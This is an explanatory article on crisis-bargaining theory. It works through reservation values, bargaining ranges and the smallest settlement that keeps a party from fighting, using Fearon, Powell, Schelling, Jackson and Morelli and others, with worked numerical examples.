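# Reservation values in crisis bargaining and the smallest settlement that keeps an actor from fighting

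## What is a reservation value, and how does the prospect of war create one?

In bargaining theory, a party's reservation value is what its best alternative to an agreement is worth to it. A party that understands its own interests will refuse any settlement worth less, because it would do better by walking away. The idea comes from the study of ordinary trade, and political scientists now apply it to disputes in which walking away means fighting. In these disputes, which they call crisis bargaining, states, governments or rebel movements negotiate over territory, revenue or power while each keeps the option of trying to take the whole by force. Much of the theory concerns how much each side must receive before it prefers a settlement to a war.

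### The lowest price a seller will take

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) starts with the sale of a house. Aruna will not sell hers for less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000 for it. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, though they disagree about which price. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching note by Rowe, calls each limit a reservation point and the distance between them the bargaining range. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, the range is negative, and no sale will happen unless one of the limits changes.

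The house is worth £50,000 to Aruna if she keeps it. Suppose another buyer makes her a fixed offer of £58,000. She will no longer accept £55,000 from Mohan, even though nothing about him or the house has changed, because she can get more from the other buyer. Her minimum depends on what else she could do with the house.

A higher minimum does not always bring a higher price. Muthoo supposes that, without the rival buyer, Aruna and Mohan would settle on £60,000, which is likely if both are equally impatient. A rival offer of £58,000 then changes nothing, because Mohan knows that she would not sell elsewhere for less than he is already offering. But he would have to match a rival offer of £63,000. A reservation value is therefore the least that a party will accept, while patience, attitude to risk and skill at haggling determine how much more it gets. People often confuse the least a party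 will accept with what it will get, and this mistake is also easy to make about war.

Parties can also deliberately change their own limits. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000. His refusal to go above $16,000 is now sincere, whereas before the bet it would have been a bluff.

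### War as a costly lottery

The historian Geoffrey Blainey compared diplomats to merchants who trade in "privileges and obligations rather than commodities". He wrote that each nation has something like a selling price and a buying price for a concession, and that sometimes the two are too far apart for the parties to agree. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) quote the passage in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory.

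If Mohan and Aruna fail to agree, he cannot get her house, but a state that fails to agree with its neighbour can try to seize the disputed territory. It may not succeed, and it bears the cost of fighting either way. Its reservation value is therefore its war payoff, which is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its cost of fighting.

The standard version of this account comes from the political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states dispute an issue that they could settle at any point along a line, such as how much of a stretch of land each will control. If they fight, one wins and picks the outcome it likes best, the other gets nothing, and both bear costs. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. He proves that, under a few assumptions, there is always some set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Each assumption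 is worth examining because the result depends on them.

Two governments may disagree about how likely each is to win a war. If they are rational, though, they know that each side has only one true probability of winning, and that conflicting estimates of it cannot both be correct.

**Positive costs.** Fearon assumes that fighting costs each side something, whoever wins. He measures these costs relative to what a side stands to gain, so two states with little to win from each other have high costs of fighting even if neither expects much damage. The assumption would fail only for a state that enjoyed war for its own sake.

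The argument assumes that the parties can divide the disputed good wherever they like. Fearon thinks this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because states can pay each other money, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families in Sicily apparently avoided costly wars among themselves by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon's difficult case is the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Nobody seems to have proposed that the Hapsburg and Hohenzollern candidates reign in alternate years, and the arrangement would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Fearon mostly blames such failures on domestic politics rather than on the nature of the disputed good.

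Each side likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. An actor that is indifferent between the two is risk-neutral, and one that prefers the guaranteed half is risk-averse. Fearon says a leader who prefers the gamble is like a compulsive gambler who accepts one bet after another until he has lost both the state and his regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like that, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

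Baliga and Sjöström list further simplifying assumptions in their survey, among them that each side acts as a single person, that war settles the matter for good, and that nobody has to choose between spending on arms and spending on anything else. Researchers have since relaxed all of these. The single-actor assumption seems most likely to matter when estimating a real reservation value, because a ruler who would enjoy the spoils while soldiers and citizens bore the losses has a much higher war payoff than the country as a whole. Fearon regards this as very important in practice, and leaves it out only because he is asking whether war can happen without it.

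### Dividing 100 dollars

Fearon illustrates the result with two players who bargain over $100. If they agree on a split, they keep what they agreed to. Otherwise they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. For either player, war is then worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30.

A risk-neutral player should accept no less than $30. If we treat the $100 as a prize of size 1, each player's war payoff is 0.3. Its smallest acceptable share is also 0.3, because that share is worth exactly as much to it as fighting.

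The first player would rather fight than accept less than $30 of the $100. If the first player receives more than $70, the second player is left with less than $30 and would rather fight. The amounts in between form the bargaining range. At exactly $30 the first player is indifferent between war and peace, and at exactly $70 the second player is. From $31 to $69, both are strictly better off with peace.

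The range is $40 wide, the same as the total cost of the war, because a peaceful settlement divides $100, while a war leaves the two players with an average of $60 between them. They can share the $40 they save by not fighting. If war cost each player only $5, the range would shrink to the splits between $45 and $55. Cheaper wars leave less room for agreement, but some room remains as long as fighting costs anything.

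A risk-averse player values the gamble at less than its average result, so it will settle for less than $30, which widens the range further. Fearon points out that if both players are risk-averse, they both prefer some splits to war even when war costs nothing.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose each player feels certain of winning. Each then values war at $80 and will accept no less, but no division of $100 gives both players that much. Because the model assumes a single true probability for the war's outcome, at most one player can be right. A bargaining range still exists, though the players can't see it, and they would find it if they pooled what they knew.

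### The puzzle of costly wars

The theory begins with the question of why wars happen at all if there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. Economists had already met it in strikes, which cost both the firm and the workers money that they could have divided between them. Powell makes this comparison in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

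Fearon argued that most explanations of war did not address why the parties failed to settle instead. Many historians held that leaders wanted most wars, in the sense that they judged the gamble worthwhile. In the 100-dollar game, a player who holds only $10 and values war at $30 has good reason to prefer fighting to the status quo. But if the other player handed over $25, the first would have $35 and the second $65, and both would be better off than if they fought. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the parties missed, or could not agree on, a third outcome that was better for both, not just that one of them preferred war to the status quo.

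He makes the same objection to the argument from anarchy, the idea that wars occur because no authority stands above states to prevent them. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to fight over something they could have settled with less loss.

Fearon offers three answers of his own:

- Each side knows things about its strength or its willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff about them, so one side may demand more than the other will bear.
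- A side may be unable to rely on the other to keep its promises, especially if the other expects to grow stronger, and so a bargain that looks good to both today may not hold.
- The prize may resist division, with no available split falling inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts that this is logically possible but finds it less convincing, for the reasons that he gives about side payments and lotteries.

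### From Schelling through Fearon to Powell

These ideas were not wholly new in 1995. Schelling's 1956 essay had already treated the sale of a house and the threat of massive retaliation as parts of one subject. He described a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement, and used the term "reservation price" for the limit beyond which a party will not go. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, made the general claim in an often-quoted line: "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Adversaries in a crisis oppose each other over the terms but share an interest in avoiding mutual ruin. He used "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, not beating the other side. He remarked that a successful labor strike may be one that never takes place, and that something similar can be true of war.

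Fearon defined the alternative to a settlement more precisely by writing down each side's chance of winning a war and its costs of fighting. This showed where the bargaining range comes from, and that its existence makes war hard to explain.

Powell then argued that the result needs fewer assumptions than Fearon had thought. If two states cannot divide a territory, a war gives it to one of them with some probability and destroys part of its value. Both states would prefer to draw lots with the same odds, which would destroy nothing, but the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the territory. On this view, an indivisible prize is a case of promises that cannot be relied on, and Fearon's three explanations for war reduce to two. The argument also covers actors who like gambling, since they could gamble by drawing lots instead of fighting.

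This seems right if the parties care only about who ends up with the prize. But Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology may rule out a coin toss as firmly as a compromise. They also cite an argument that disputes over sacred places have no middle ground, because each side will accept only complete victory. If that is what the parties want, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war, and so no puzzle about why they fight. Whether many real disputes are like this is a factual question that Fearon's theorem cannot settle.

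Powell also doubted that hidden information explained as much as researchers had thought. He reports that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. It is hard to believe that the fighters were still unsure of each other's strength after so long. He also thought the approach of the Second World War fit the explanation poorly. In the simple models, a side that knows its opponent's minimum always does better to offer it than to fight. In the 100-dollar game, a player who offers $30 keeps $70, while war would bring an expected $30. Yet during 1939 Britain grew surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it.

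Powell therefore turned to bargains that fail because the parties cannot trust each other to keep them, even when both know everything relevant. He acknowledged that no theorem shows that hidden information cannot sustain a long war, and he described the change of emphasis as a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

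## How is the smallest acceptable settlement calculated?

The two players who bargained over $100 were evenly matched. Most disputes are less equal, so suppose that a weaker and a stronger party dispute a prize of size 1. The weaker party would win a war with probability 0.3, and fighting would cost each side 0.1, a tenth of what the whole prize is worth to it. If the weaker party fights, it can expect

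0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.2.

An actor's war payoff is p − c, where p is its chance of winning and c is its cost of fighting. If the actor is risk-neutral and this payoff is 0.2, its smallest acceptable share is also 0.2.

The stronger party wins with probability 0.7 and bears the same cost, so war is worth 0.6 to it and it will give up at most 0.4 of the prize. In symbols, if the weaker party gets x, the stronger keeps 1 − x, which must be at least (1 − p) − c, where c is now the stronger party's own cost, so x can be at most p + c. The bargaining range runs from 0.2, the least the weaker party will accept (the floor), to 0.4, the most the stronger party will concede (the ceiling).

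Fearon describes the range in the same way, from p minus one side's cost to p plus the other's. As in the 100-dollar game, its width is the sum of the two costs and doesn't depend on p. An uneven balance of power therefore shifts the range but doesn't narrow it, unless one end would fall below 0 or above 1.

At exactly 0.2 the weaker party is indifferent between settling and fighting, but in the bargaining game that Powell analyses it always accepts. If it sometimes refused, the other side would do better by offering slightly more. Outside a model, the offering side would want a larger margin, since nobody knows p or c to two decimal places.

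### Where in the range the parties settle

An even split of the savings from peace would give the weaker party 0.3. A settlement at 0.21 would prevent war just as well, provided both parties understand their positions and trust each other to keep to it.

The division the parties reach depends on the bargaining procedure. In one of Fearon's models, one state changes the situation, for instance by occupying some land, and the other must accept the change or go to war. If neither side is hiding anything, the first state will push until the other is only just willing to accept. The weaker party ends up with 0.2 if the stronger party moves first and 0.4 if the weaker party does, although strength and costs are the same in both cases.

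Powell uses a procedure in which a peaceful change needs the consent of both sides. One side proposes a new division, and the other can accept it, reject it or go to war. After a rejection, the proposer can attack or leave things as they are. What the weaker party already holds now matters. Let the stronger party make the proposal:

- If the weaker party holds 0.1, it would rather fight than carry on, and the stronger party raises its share to 0.2.
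- If it holds 0.3, it can reject any cut. The stronger party already has 0.7 and would get only 0.6 by attacking, so it does nothing.
- If it holds 0.5, the stronger party would gain by attacking. The weaker party then has to choose between a war worth 0.2 and whatever the stronger party proposes, and the stronger party proposes 0.2.

Under these rules, the weaker party is better off starting with 0.3 than with 0.5. This odd result arises because the stronger party makes the only offer, but part of it holds more generally. A party whose share has fallen well behind its military strength can credibly threaten one whose share is far ahead of its strength.

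Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find that for any equilibrium outcome of a complicated negotiation, even one with counteroffers, mediators and delays, some take-it-or-leave-it offer has the same risk of war and the same division of the benefits. A state that could choose the procedure would pick an ultimatum, or something with the same result. The right to make the last offer is therefore valuable, worth up to 0.2 of the prize in the running example. The floor is the least that would keep the peace, but predicting the actual settlement also requires knowing who gets to name the terms.

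### When war destroys part of the prize

So far, each side has borne its own cost of war, whoever wins. This suits costs such as soldiers' lives and money spent on arms. But war can also damage the thing in dispute, as when two armies fight over a city. Powell represents this by letting war destroy a fraction d of the prize. The winner gets what is left, 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing, so a side that wins with probability p has an expected war payoff of p(1 − d).

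In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses this version to study a possible conflict between people and AI systems that have broadly human abilities and different goals. In one of his examples, a side has a 30% chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to that side and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to its opponent. The opponent will concede up to 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, so both sides can accept a settlement that gives the first side between 0.24 and 0.44 of the resources.

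Goldstein misstates the upper end of the range. He gives the range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second expression is the share that the opponent must keep, and the ceiling is 1 minus that. In his other example, where the chances are even, both of his expressions equal 0.4, which would leave only one acceptable division, when in fact any division from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. The error does not affect his argument, which requires only that some division be better for both sides than war.

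War wastes 0.2 in total in both the running example and Goldstein's, but the weaker party's floor is 0.2 in the first and 0.24 in the second because the loss is divided differently. In the running example, a party pays 0.1 for its army whether it wins or loses. In Goldstein's, war damages the prize, which hurts only the winner. The weaker party wins with probability 0.3, so its expected loss from the damage is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the stronger party's is 0.14.

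The choice between the two forms matters most for very weak parties. If p is 0.05 and d is 0.2, the war payoff is 0.04, and p(1 − d) can never be negative. With the same p and a c of 0.1, p − c is −0.05, so the party would rather have nothing than fight. Most wars probably involve both kinds of loss, and the two forms can be combined as p(1 − d) − c. If p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and c is 0.1, the smallest acceptable settlement is 0.14.

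### Costs measured against the value of winning

The number c, as Fearon defines it, depends on the value of winning as well as on the damage. Suppose that the prize is a province worth $50 billion to the weaker party, and that a war would cost it $5 billion. War is then worth 0.3 × 50 − 5 = $10 billion to it, which is a fifth of the value of the province. More generally, if the prize is worth V to a party and fighting costs it K, its smallest acceptable share x satisfies

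xV = pV − K, and so x = p − K/V.

This ratio K/V is c in the formula. If the province were worth only $20 billion to the weaker party, the same $5 billion war would make c 0.25 and lower the floor to 0.05. If the province were worth $100 billion, c would be 0.05 and the floor 0.25.

A risk-neutral party's floor never rises above its chance of winning, however much it cares about the prize. Increasing the province's value from $50 billion to $500 billion raises the floor only from 0.2 to 0.29. A party that cares intensely but would probably lose still does better to accept a settlement of 0.3 than to fight.

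The same reasoning applies to the stronger party. If the province is worth only $20 billion to it and war would cost it $5 billion, its c is 0.25 and it will concede up to 0.55 of the province. It would give up more than half to an opponent it would beat seven times out of ten, because war costs too much relative to the province's value.

This is also why the formula is hard to apply to a real rival. An outsider can count tanks and reasonably estimate p, but c depends on how much the rival wants the prize. Fearon uses this to correct Blainey, who held that states that agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight. Two states can agree about who would win and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other wants the prize.

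### Risk aversion

A risk-averse actor will accept less than p − c. How much less depends on how much it values each share of the prize. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a university lecture that puts Fearon's argument into equations, models the value of a share x as x raised to a power. A power of 1 means the actor is risk-neutral, a lower power means it is risk-averse, and a higher power means it likes to gamble.

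With a power of one half, a share's value is its square root, so a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. The weaker party's war payoff is still 0.2, because the whole prize is still worth 1 and nothing is still worth 0. But a share of 0.04 is now worth 0.2 to it, so its smallest acceptable share falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

Most of this fall comes from the party's dislike of the gamble. If fighting had no cost, the war payoff would be 0.3 and the floor would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0.3 for a risk-neutral party. The cost of fighting lowers the floor from 0.09 to 0.04. If the stronger party has the same attitude to risk, it needs to keep only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it will concede up to 0.64. The range of settlements both parties would accept therefore grows from 0.2–0.4 to 0.04–0.64.

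In a similar example from the lecture, one nation wins with probability 0.4 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.2. If both nations are risk-neutral, they will accept any settlement that gives that nation a share between 0.2 and 0.6. If each nation's utility is its share raised to the power of one half, the range widens to 0.04–0.84. At a power of 1.5, which makes both nations mildly risk-seeking, it narrows to about 0.34–0.46, and at a power of 2 no fixed division satisfies both.

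The cost c is a loss of worth, and under a square-root curve the same loss of worth can correspond to very different amounts of material damage. A hundredth of the prize is worth 0.1 to an actor with nothing, but an actor that holds the whole prize would have to lose nineteen hundredths of it to be worse off by 0.1. An analyst who knows the damage in money therefore has to convert it to worth before subtracting it, and the result depends on how rich the actor already is.

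The figure of 0.04 deserves little weight, because nobody can observe a government's curve, and a slightly different one, such as a power of 0.8, raises the smallest acceptable settlement to about 0.13. An actor can also have a curve like this for reasons that have little to do with gambling, for example because a small share would achieve most of its aims.

### Promises that may not be kept

A settlement usually contains promises, and the party receiving them may doubt that the other side will keep them. Let q be the probability it assigns to getting what it is offered. If it expects to get nothing when the promise is not kept, an offer of x is worth q × x to it, so a party with a reservation value of r will accept only if x is at least r/q. In the running example r is 0.2, so at q = 0.5 the weaker party needs a promise of 0.4.

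That is also the ceiling, so if the weaker party's trust falls any lower, no promise the stronger party is willing to make will be enough, even one it intends to keep. In general, a promise can keep the peace only if q is at least the floor divided by the ceiling.

Doubt that a promise will be kept raises the smallest acceptable settlement more for a risk-averse party. With the square-root curve, the promised share must have a utility of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which corresponds to a share of 0.16. This is four times the party's minimum without doubt, 0.04, while the risk-neutral party's minimum only doubles.

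The r/q rule assumes that a party can no longer fight once it has been cheated. If it could still fight just as well, it would risk nothing by accepting, and 0.2 would still be enough. Suppose instead that it could fight later but from a worse position, so that war would then be worth only 0.1 to it. At q = 0.5, half of x plus half of 0.1 must equal 0.2, so the smallest acceptable x is 0.3. Disarming as part of a settlement is dangerous because it leaves a party in a worse position to fight if it is cheated, so it raises the smallest settlement the party will accept.

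Handing over part of the settlement immediately lowers the smallest acceptable settlement again. If the stronger party transfers 0.1 at once, promises need to cover only the remaining 0.1, which takes a promise of 0.2 at q = 0.5. The total is then 0.3 instead of 0.4.

### What moves the floor and the ceiling

If both parties are risk-neutral and trust each other, the smallest settlement the weaker party will accept (the floor) is its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. The largest settlement the stronger party will offer (the ceiling) is that same chance plus the stronger party's cost of fighting. The table shows the running example changing one step at a time.

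| Change to the running example | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weaker party's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weaker party's own cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Stronger party's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both sides' costs rise to 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

A better chance of winning for the weaker party raises both the smallest settlement it will accept and the largest the stronger party will offer. Lower costs of fighting for the weaker party raise only the smallest settlement it will accept.

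The power to hurt differs from the power to win because it can raise what an opponent will concede without changing the smallest settlement its holder will accept. Suppose the weaker party acquires missiles that could wreck the stronger party's cities but could not stop its army. The stronger party will now concede up to 0.6 to avoid a war. The weaker party is no more likely to win and would suffer no less, so it still prefers a settlement of 0.2 to fighting. If the stronger party makes the final offer and knows the weaker party would accept 0.2, the missiles may not improve the weaker party's settlement.

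Missiles can protect what the weaker party already has. In Powell's game, a weaker party holding 0.5 could lose most of it, because the stronger party would gain by attacking. Once war costs the stronger party 0.3, attacking is worth only 0.4 to it, less than the 0.5 it keeps by not attacking. The missiles also help if the weaker party sets the terms, since it can then ask for 0.6.

Each side calculates its end of the range from its own estimate of p, and the estimates may differ. According to Fearon, before the war of 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Suppose that the Russians put their chance at 0.9 and that each side's cost of fighting was 0.1. Japan would have needed at least 0.4, and Russia would have conceded no more than 0.2. With these estimates,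 there is a settlement both sides would accept only if their combined costs are at least 0.4, the amount by which their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.

### Whose costs count

The calculation so far treats each party as a single person. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli study leaders who decide whether to go to war but whose share of the gains may differ from their share of the losses. They define a leader's political bias as the fraction of the spoils he would get, divided by the fraction of the country's wealth he has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. A leader with a bias of 3 gives the gains three times as much weight relative to the losses. The bias can also come from gains other than money, such as a general's added power after a victory or a president's better chance of re-election in wartime. It can be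 less than 1 if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 by fighting, so he would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. A leader with a bias of 3 counts gains at three times their value, so his expected spoils of 20 count as 60. His expected losses are 30, the cost of 10 plus an even chance of losing 40, so war is worth 30 to him. A payment from the other country also counts threefold, because he takes the same fraction of it as he would of the spoils. A payment of 10 is therefore just enough to keep him from fighting, and it is also the most that an unbiased rival would pay.

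The same arithmetic gives a required payment of 20 − 30/B for any bias B above 1.5. The payment is 5 at a bias of 2 and 10 at a bias of 3. If the bias is above 3, the leader wants more than an unbiased rival will give, and they go to war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want to fight, and no payment can prevent war.

There is no bargaining range here, even though both sides know everything relevant and could keep their promises. Jackson and Morelli also prove that this cannot happen between two unbiased leaders who can make payments and commit to peace. They offer this as one explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other. The explanation holds only to the extent that democratic leaders are less biased, which Jackson and Morelli assume but do not test. They accept that two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could go to war.

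Avoiding the costs of war makes a leader more demanding but does not, by itself, remove the bargaining range. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) changes only the cost of fighting. A citizen's war payoff is p − c and the leader's is p − λc, where λ (lambda) is how heavily the cost falls on him. If the weaker party's leader bears a fifth of what a citizen bears, the smallest settlement he will accept is 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, compared with 0.2 for a citizen. Even a leader who bore no cost would settle for 0.3, and the stronger party would concede that. Leaders in Jackson and Morelli's model can remove the bargaining range because they also discount the territory and wealth that their country would lose in a defeat.

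Liu also requires that both leaders and citizens prefer the settlement to war. If everyone in the country gets the same from a settlement, the smallest acceptable one is the more demanding group's minimum, 0.28 here. But Liu allows a settlement to be worth more to a leader than to a citizen, and the total needed to satisfy the country is then an average of the two minimums, weighted by how much leaders count in its politics. With a weight of 0.1 on the leader, that is 0.208. Satisfying a belligerent leader separately can therefore take a much smaller settlement than raising the whole country's share to his level.

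A larger payment can also lead to war if it raises the recipient's chance of winning. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a leader with a bias of 4 faces an unbiased rival of equal wealth, and the winner would take only a tenth of the loser's wealth. If the leader could bind himself to peace, a payment of 1.25 would satisfy him. If he can't, he will compare peace with a war fought after he has received the payment, and he needs at least 6.25 even if the payment leaves the odds unchanged. The rival is willing to pay 10. But if a payment of 10 raised the leader's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, he would take it and attack, while a payment of 8 that barely changed the odds would keep the peace.

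Citizens who don't want a war may still want a leader who is biased towards one. In the example with spoils of 40, a country with a leader of bias 3 receives 10 from an unbiased neighbour, and a country with an unbiased leader receives nothing. Like Schelling's house buyer with his bet, the country has raised its own minimum, in this case by handing the decision to someone with different interests. This helps only if the neighbour doesn't do the same, because two leaders of bias 3 will fight. When Jackson and Morelli let countries choose leaders before they know how large the spoils of a war would be, the first to choose sometimes takes the more biased leader and accepts some risk of war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends their model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, finds that a country that can select its leader will always select one biased towards war.

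## When does offering a party nothing lead to war?

So far, the stronger party has been willing to give the weaker one enough to keep it from fighting. Now it claims the whole prize instead. We call a side that can set the terms of a division the dominant party, and a side that it leaves with no share the excluded party. In the running example, the excluded party can accept nothing or fight for an expected 0.2, so it fights. The dominant party expects 0.6 from war, but it could have kept 0.8 by giving up 0.2.

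The excluded party does as well by fighting as it would have by accepting a share of 0.2. The dominant party bears the whole loss from war, including the other side's cost of fighting. As Powell shows, the dominant party does better by conceding the minimum than by fighting, however large that minimum is, so greed alone is a poor reason for offering nothing to a party that would fight.

If both sides know the figures, any offer below 0.2 has the same result as offering nothing. But some parties have no minimum above zero and will accept exclusion.

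### When a party will accept nothing

An excluded party gets 0 if it gives in and p − c if it fights, where p is its chance of winning and c is its cost of fighting, so it fights when p exceeds c. Baliga and Sjöström explicitly assume this condition holds in one of their bargaining games, where each player "would rather fight than get nothing". Without the assumption, a dominant party can sometimes keep the whole prize without a war. A party whose war payoff is negative would refuse only a settlement worth less than that payoff, and no share of the prize is worth less than zero, so it gives in even when offered nothing.

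Because c shrinks as the value of the prize grows, a weak party may refuse exclusion because it values the prize highly. Suppose a party has a 5% chance of winning a province that is worth $50 billion to it. If offered nothing, it will fight when war would cost it less than $2.5 billion. If the province were worth $500 billion to it, it would fight at any cost below $25 billion. In both cases, the smallest share it would accept is under 0.05, so a small offer would prevent the war.

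Risk aversion lowers the smallest share that a party will accept, but a risk-averse party that is offered nothing fights under the same condition as a risk-neutral one, as long as their costs of fighting are equal in utility.

If the only harm a party suffers from war is damage to the prize, it always expects to gain something by fighting. A very weak party therefore accepts exclusion only if defeat would also harm it in other ways. Rebels whom the government can hunt down after a defeat lose heavily. A group that can attack from a distance and disappear may lose very little, so a dominant party that ignores it because it is weak has considered its probability of winning, p, but not how little it would lose by fighting.

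A dominant party can also try to make it safe to offer nothing. In the running example, the weaker party would accept nothing if its chance of winning fell to 0.1 or its cost of fighting rose to 0.3. If new fortifications achieved either change at a cost of 0.15 of the prize, the dominant party would keep 0.85, more than the 0.8 it keeps by settling. If they cost 0.25, it would keep only 0.75, so it should settle.

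Powell points out that many models of war leave out the cost of armies, which a state must keep paying while the threat lasts. This cost can make a settlement worse than war. Suppose the dominant party gives the weaker one 0.2 but must also spend 0.25 on guarding what it keeps. It is left with 0.55, so it would do better to fight for an expected 0.6, hoping to remove the threat for good.

### What the party already holds

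Offering a party nothing can mean either leaving it with what it has or taking that away. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo, and satisfied otherwise. In the running example, the weaker party is dissatisfied if it holds less than 0.2, and the stronger party is dissatisfied if the weaker one holds more than 0.4. If the weaker party holds something in between, both are satisfied. If they agree on the odds, they cannot both be dissatisfied, because together they hold the whole prize and a war would leave them with a total of 0.8.

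The stronger party's announcement that it will concede nothing does not always lead to war. If the weaker party holds a quarter of the disputed land and keeps it, neither side has a reason to fight. But if the weaker party holds only a tenth, the stronger party's refusal to give up more is enough to start a war.

The weaker party is less secure if the stronger one can seize land first and leave the weaker party to decide whether to respond. The stronger party would then reduce the weaker party's holding from 0.25 to 0.2 and stop there, because taking the rest would lead to war.

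Some prizes have no holder yet, such as a newly discovered mineral deposit that several states could reach. A party whose share starts at zero is satisfied only if its cost of fighting is at least as large as its chance of winning.

### When exclusion is worse than nothing

An excluded party gets 0 only if the dominant party otherwise leaves it alone. The dominant party may instead persecute it by confiscating what it owned before the dispute, or by enslaving or killing its members. Let s be the severity of this persecution relative to the value of the prize, so that exclusion is worth −s.

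A party with a 0.05 chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.2 values war at −0.15, so it would accept a settlement that gave it nothing if it could live in peace. If exclusion means persecution worth −0.2, it will fight, because −0.15 is less bad. In general, a party offered nothing fights when its chance of winning, p, plus its loss from persecution, s, exceeds its cost of fighting, c. Here p + s is 0.25 and c is 0.2.

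A guarantee of safety would prevent this war without any share of the prize, since a safe peace with no share is worth 0 to this party. The guarantee doesn't have to be very reliable. If the party believes the dominant party will keep its word with probability q, the guarantee is worth −0.2 × (1 − q) to it, which is better than the −0.15 it expects from war when q is above a quarter. The dominant party gives up only whatever it hoped to gain from persecution.

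These figures assume that a party that fights and loses suffers its cost of fighting and nothing more. A victor might persecute the losers anyway. War would then be worth

0.05 − 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.34,

and this party would submit. The condition for fighting becomes p(1 + s) > c, which is much harder for a weak party to meet. Which condition applies depends on whether resistance lets many people escape. It also depends on how much worse fighting makes their situation. People whom the dominant party intends to kill in any case lose little by resisting, so their c is close to zero and even a tiny chance of success is worth taking.

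The danger of persecution can also prevent a settlement that includes a share for the weaker party. In the running example, a weaker party that believes the stronger one has an even chance of keeping its promise needs to be promised 0.4, the most the stronger party will concede. If a broken promise would also bring persecution worth −0.2, the weaker party needs a promise of x such that 0.5x − 0.5(0.2) = 0.2. This gives x = 0.6, which is more than the stronger party will concede.

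Even a party that expects no persecution may fight if it fears an attack. Suppose the excluded party, whose cost of fighting is 0.2, can raise its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.15 by striking first. Striking first is worth −0.05, being attacked first is worth −0.15, and peace is worth 0. The party will strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than one in three.

Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of problem the Hobbesian trap, and their model shows how it can spread. Each player knows how averse it is to attacking, but not how averse the other is. A few possible opponents would attack whatever happens. The peaceful players least averse to attacking strike first out of fear of those few, and slightly more averse players then strike out of fear of both groups. Under some conditions everyone attacks, even though truly aggressive players are very rare and all the others would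 have preferred peace. Conceding more of the prize may do little to calm a party that attacks out of fear, but evidence that it is safe could.

### Why a dominant party might still offer nothing

The dominant party in the running example loses 0.2 by offering nothing. The simplest explanation for why it would do so is that it misjudges its opponent. It would have to think that the weaker party's cost of fighting was above 0.3, when it is 0.1, or that the weaker party's chance of winning was below 0.1. Blainey, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, gives examples of rulers who seized land and apparently expected no war. Louis XIV began to take territory from Spain in 1701, Frederick the Great invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, and Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria in 1778. Heavy fighting followed in each case.

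Fearon separates three ways in which two sides can come to disagree about who would win:

- Leaders may believe their own nationalist talk about the courage of their soldiers.
- Military analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated.
- One side may know something that the other does not.

Only the last is compatible with full rationality, since two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. A dominant party that despises its opponent seems especially likely to make the first mistake, and better intelligence would not necessarily correct it.

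A dominant party that understands the odds may still refuse to settle on principle, because it finds the other side's values abhorrent. This reason is weaker than it looks, because war gives the other side the whole prize three times in ten. Suppose the dominant party dislikes each unit of the prize the weaker party gets as much as it values each unit it gets itself. A settlement of 0.2 is then worth 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the dominant party, down from 0.8, but war is worth only 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3. The largest share it will concede falls from 0.4 to 0.35. With stronger hatred that share falls closer to 0.3, the weaker party's chance of winning, but it never gets as low as 0.2, so a dominant party that wants as little as possible to go to abhorrent purposes should still settle.

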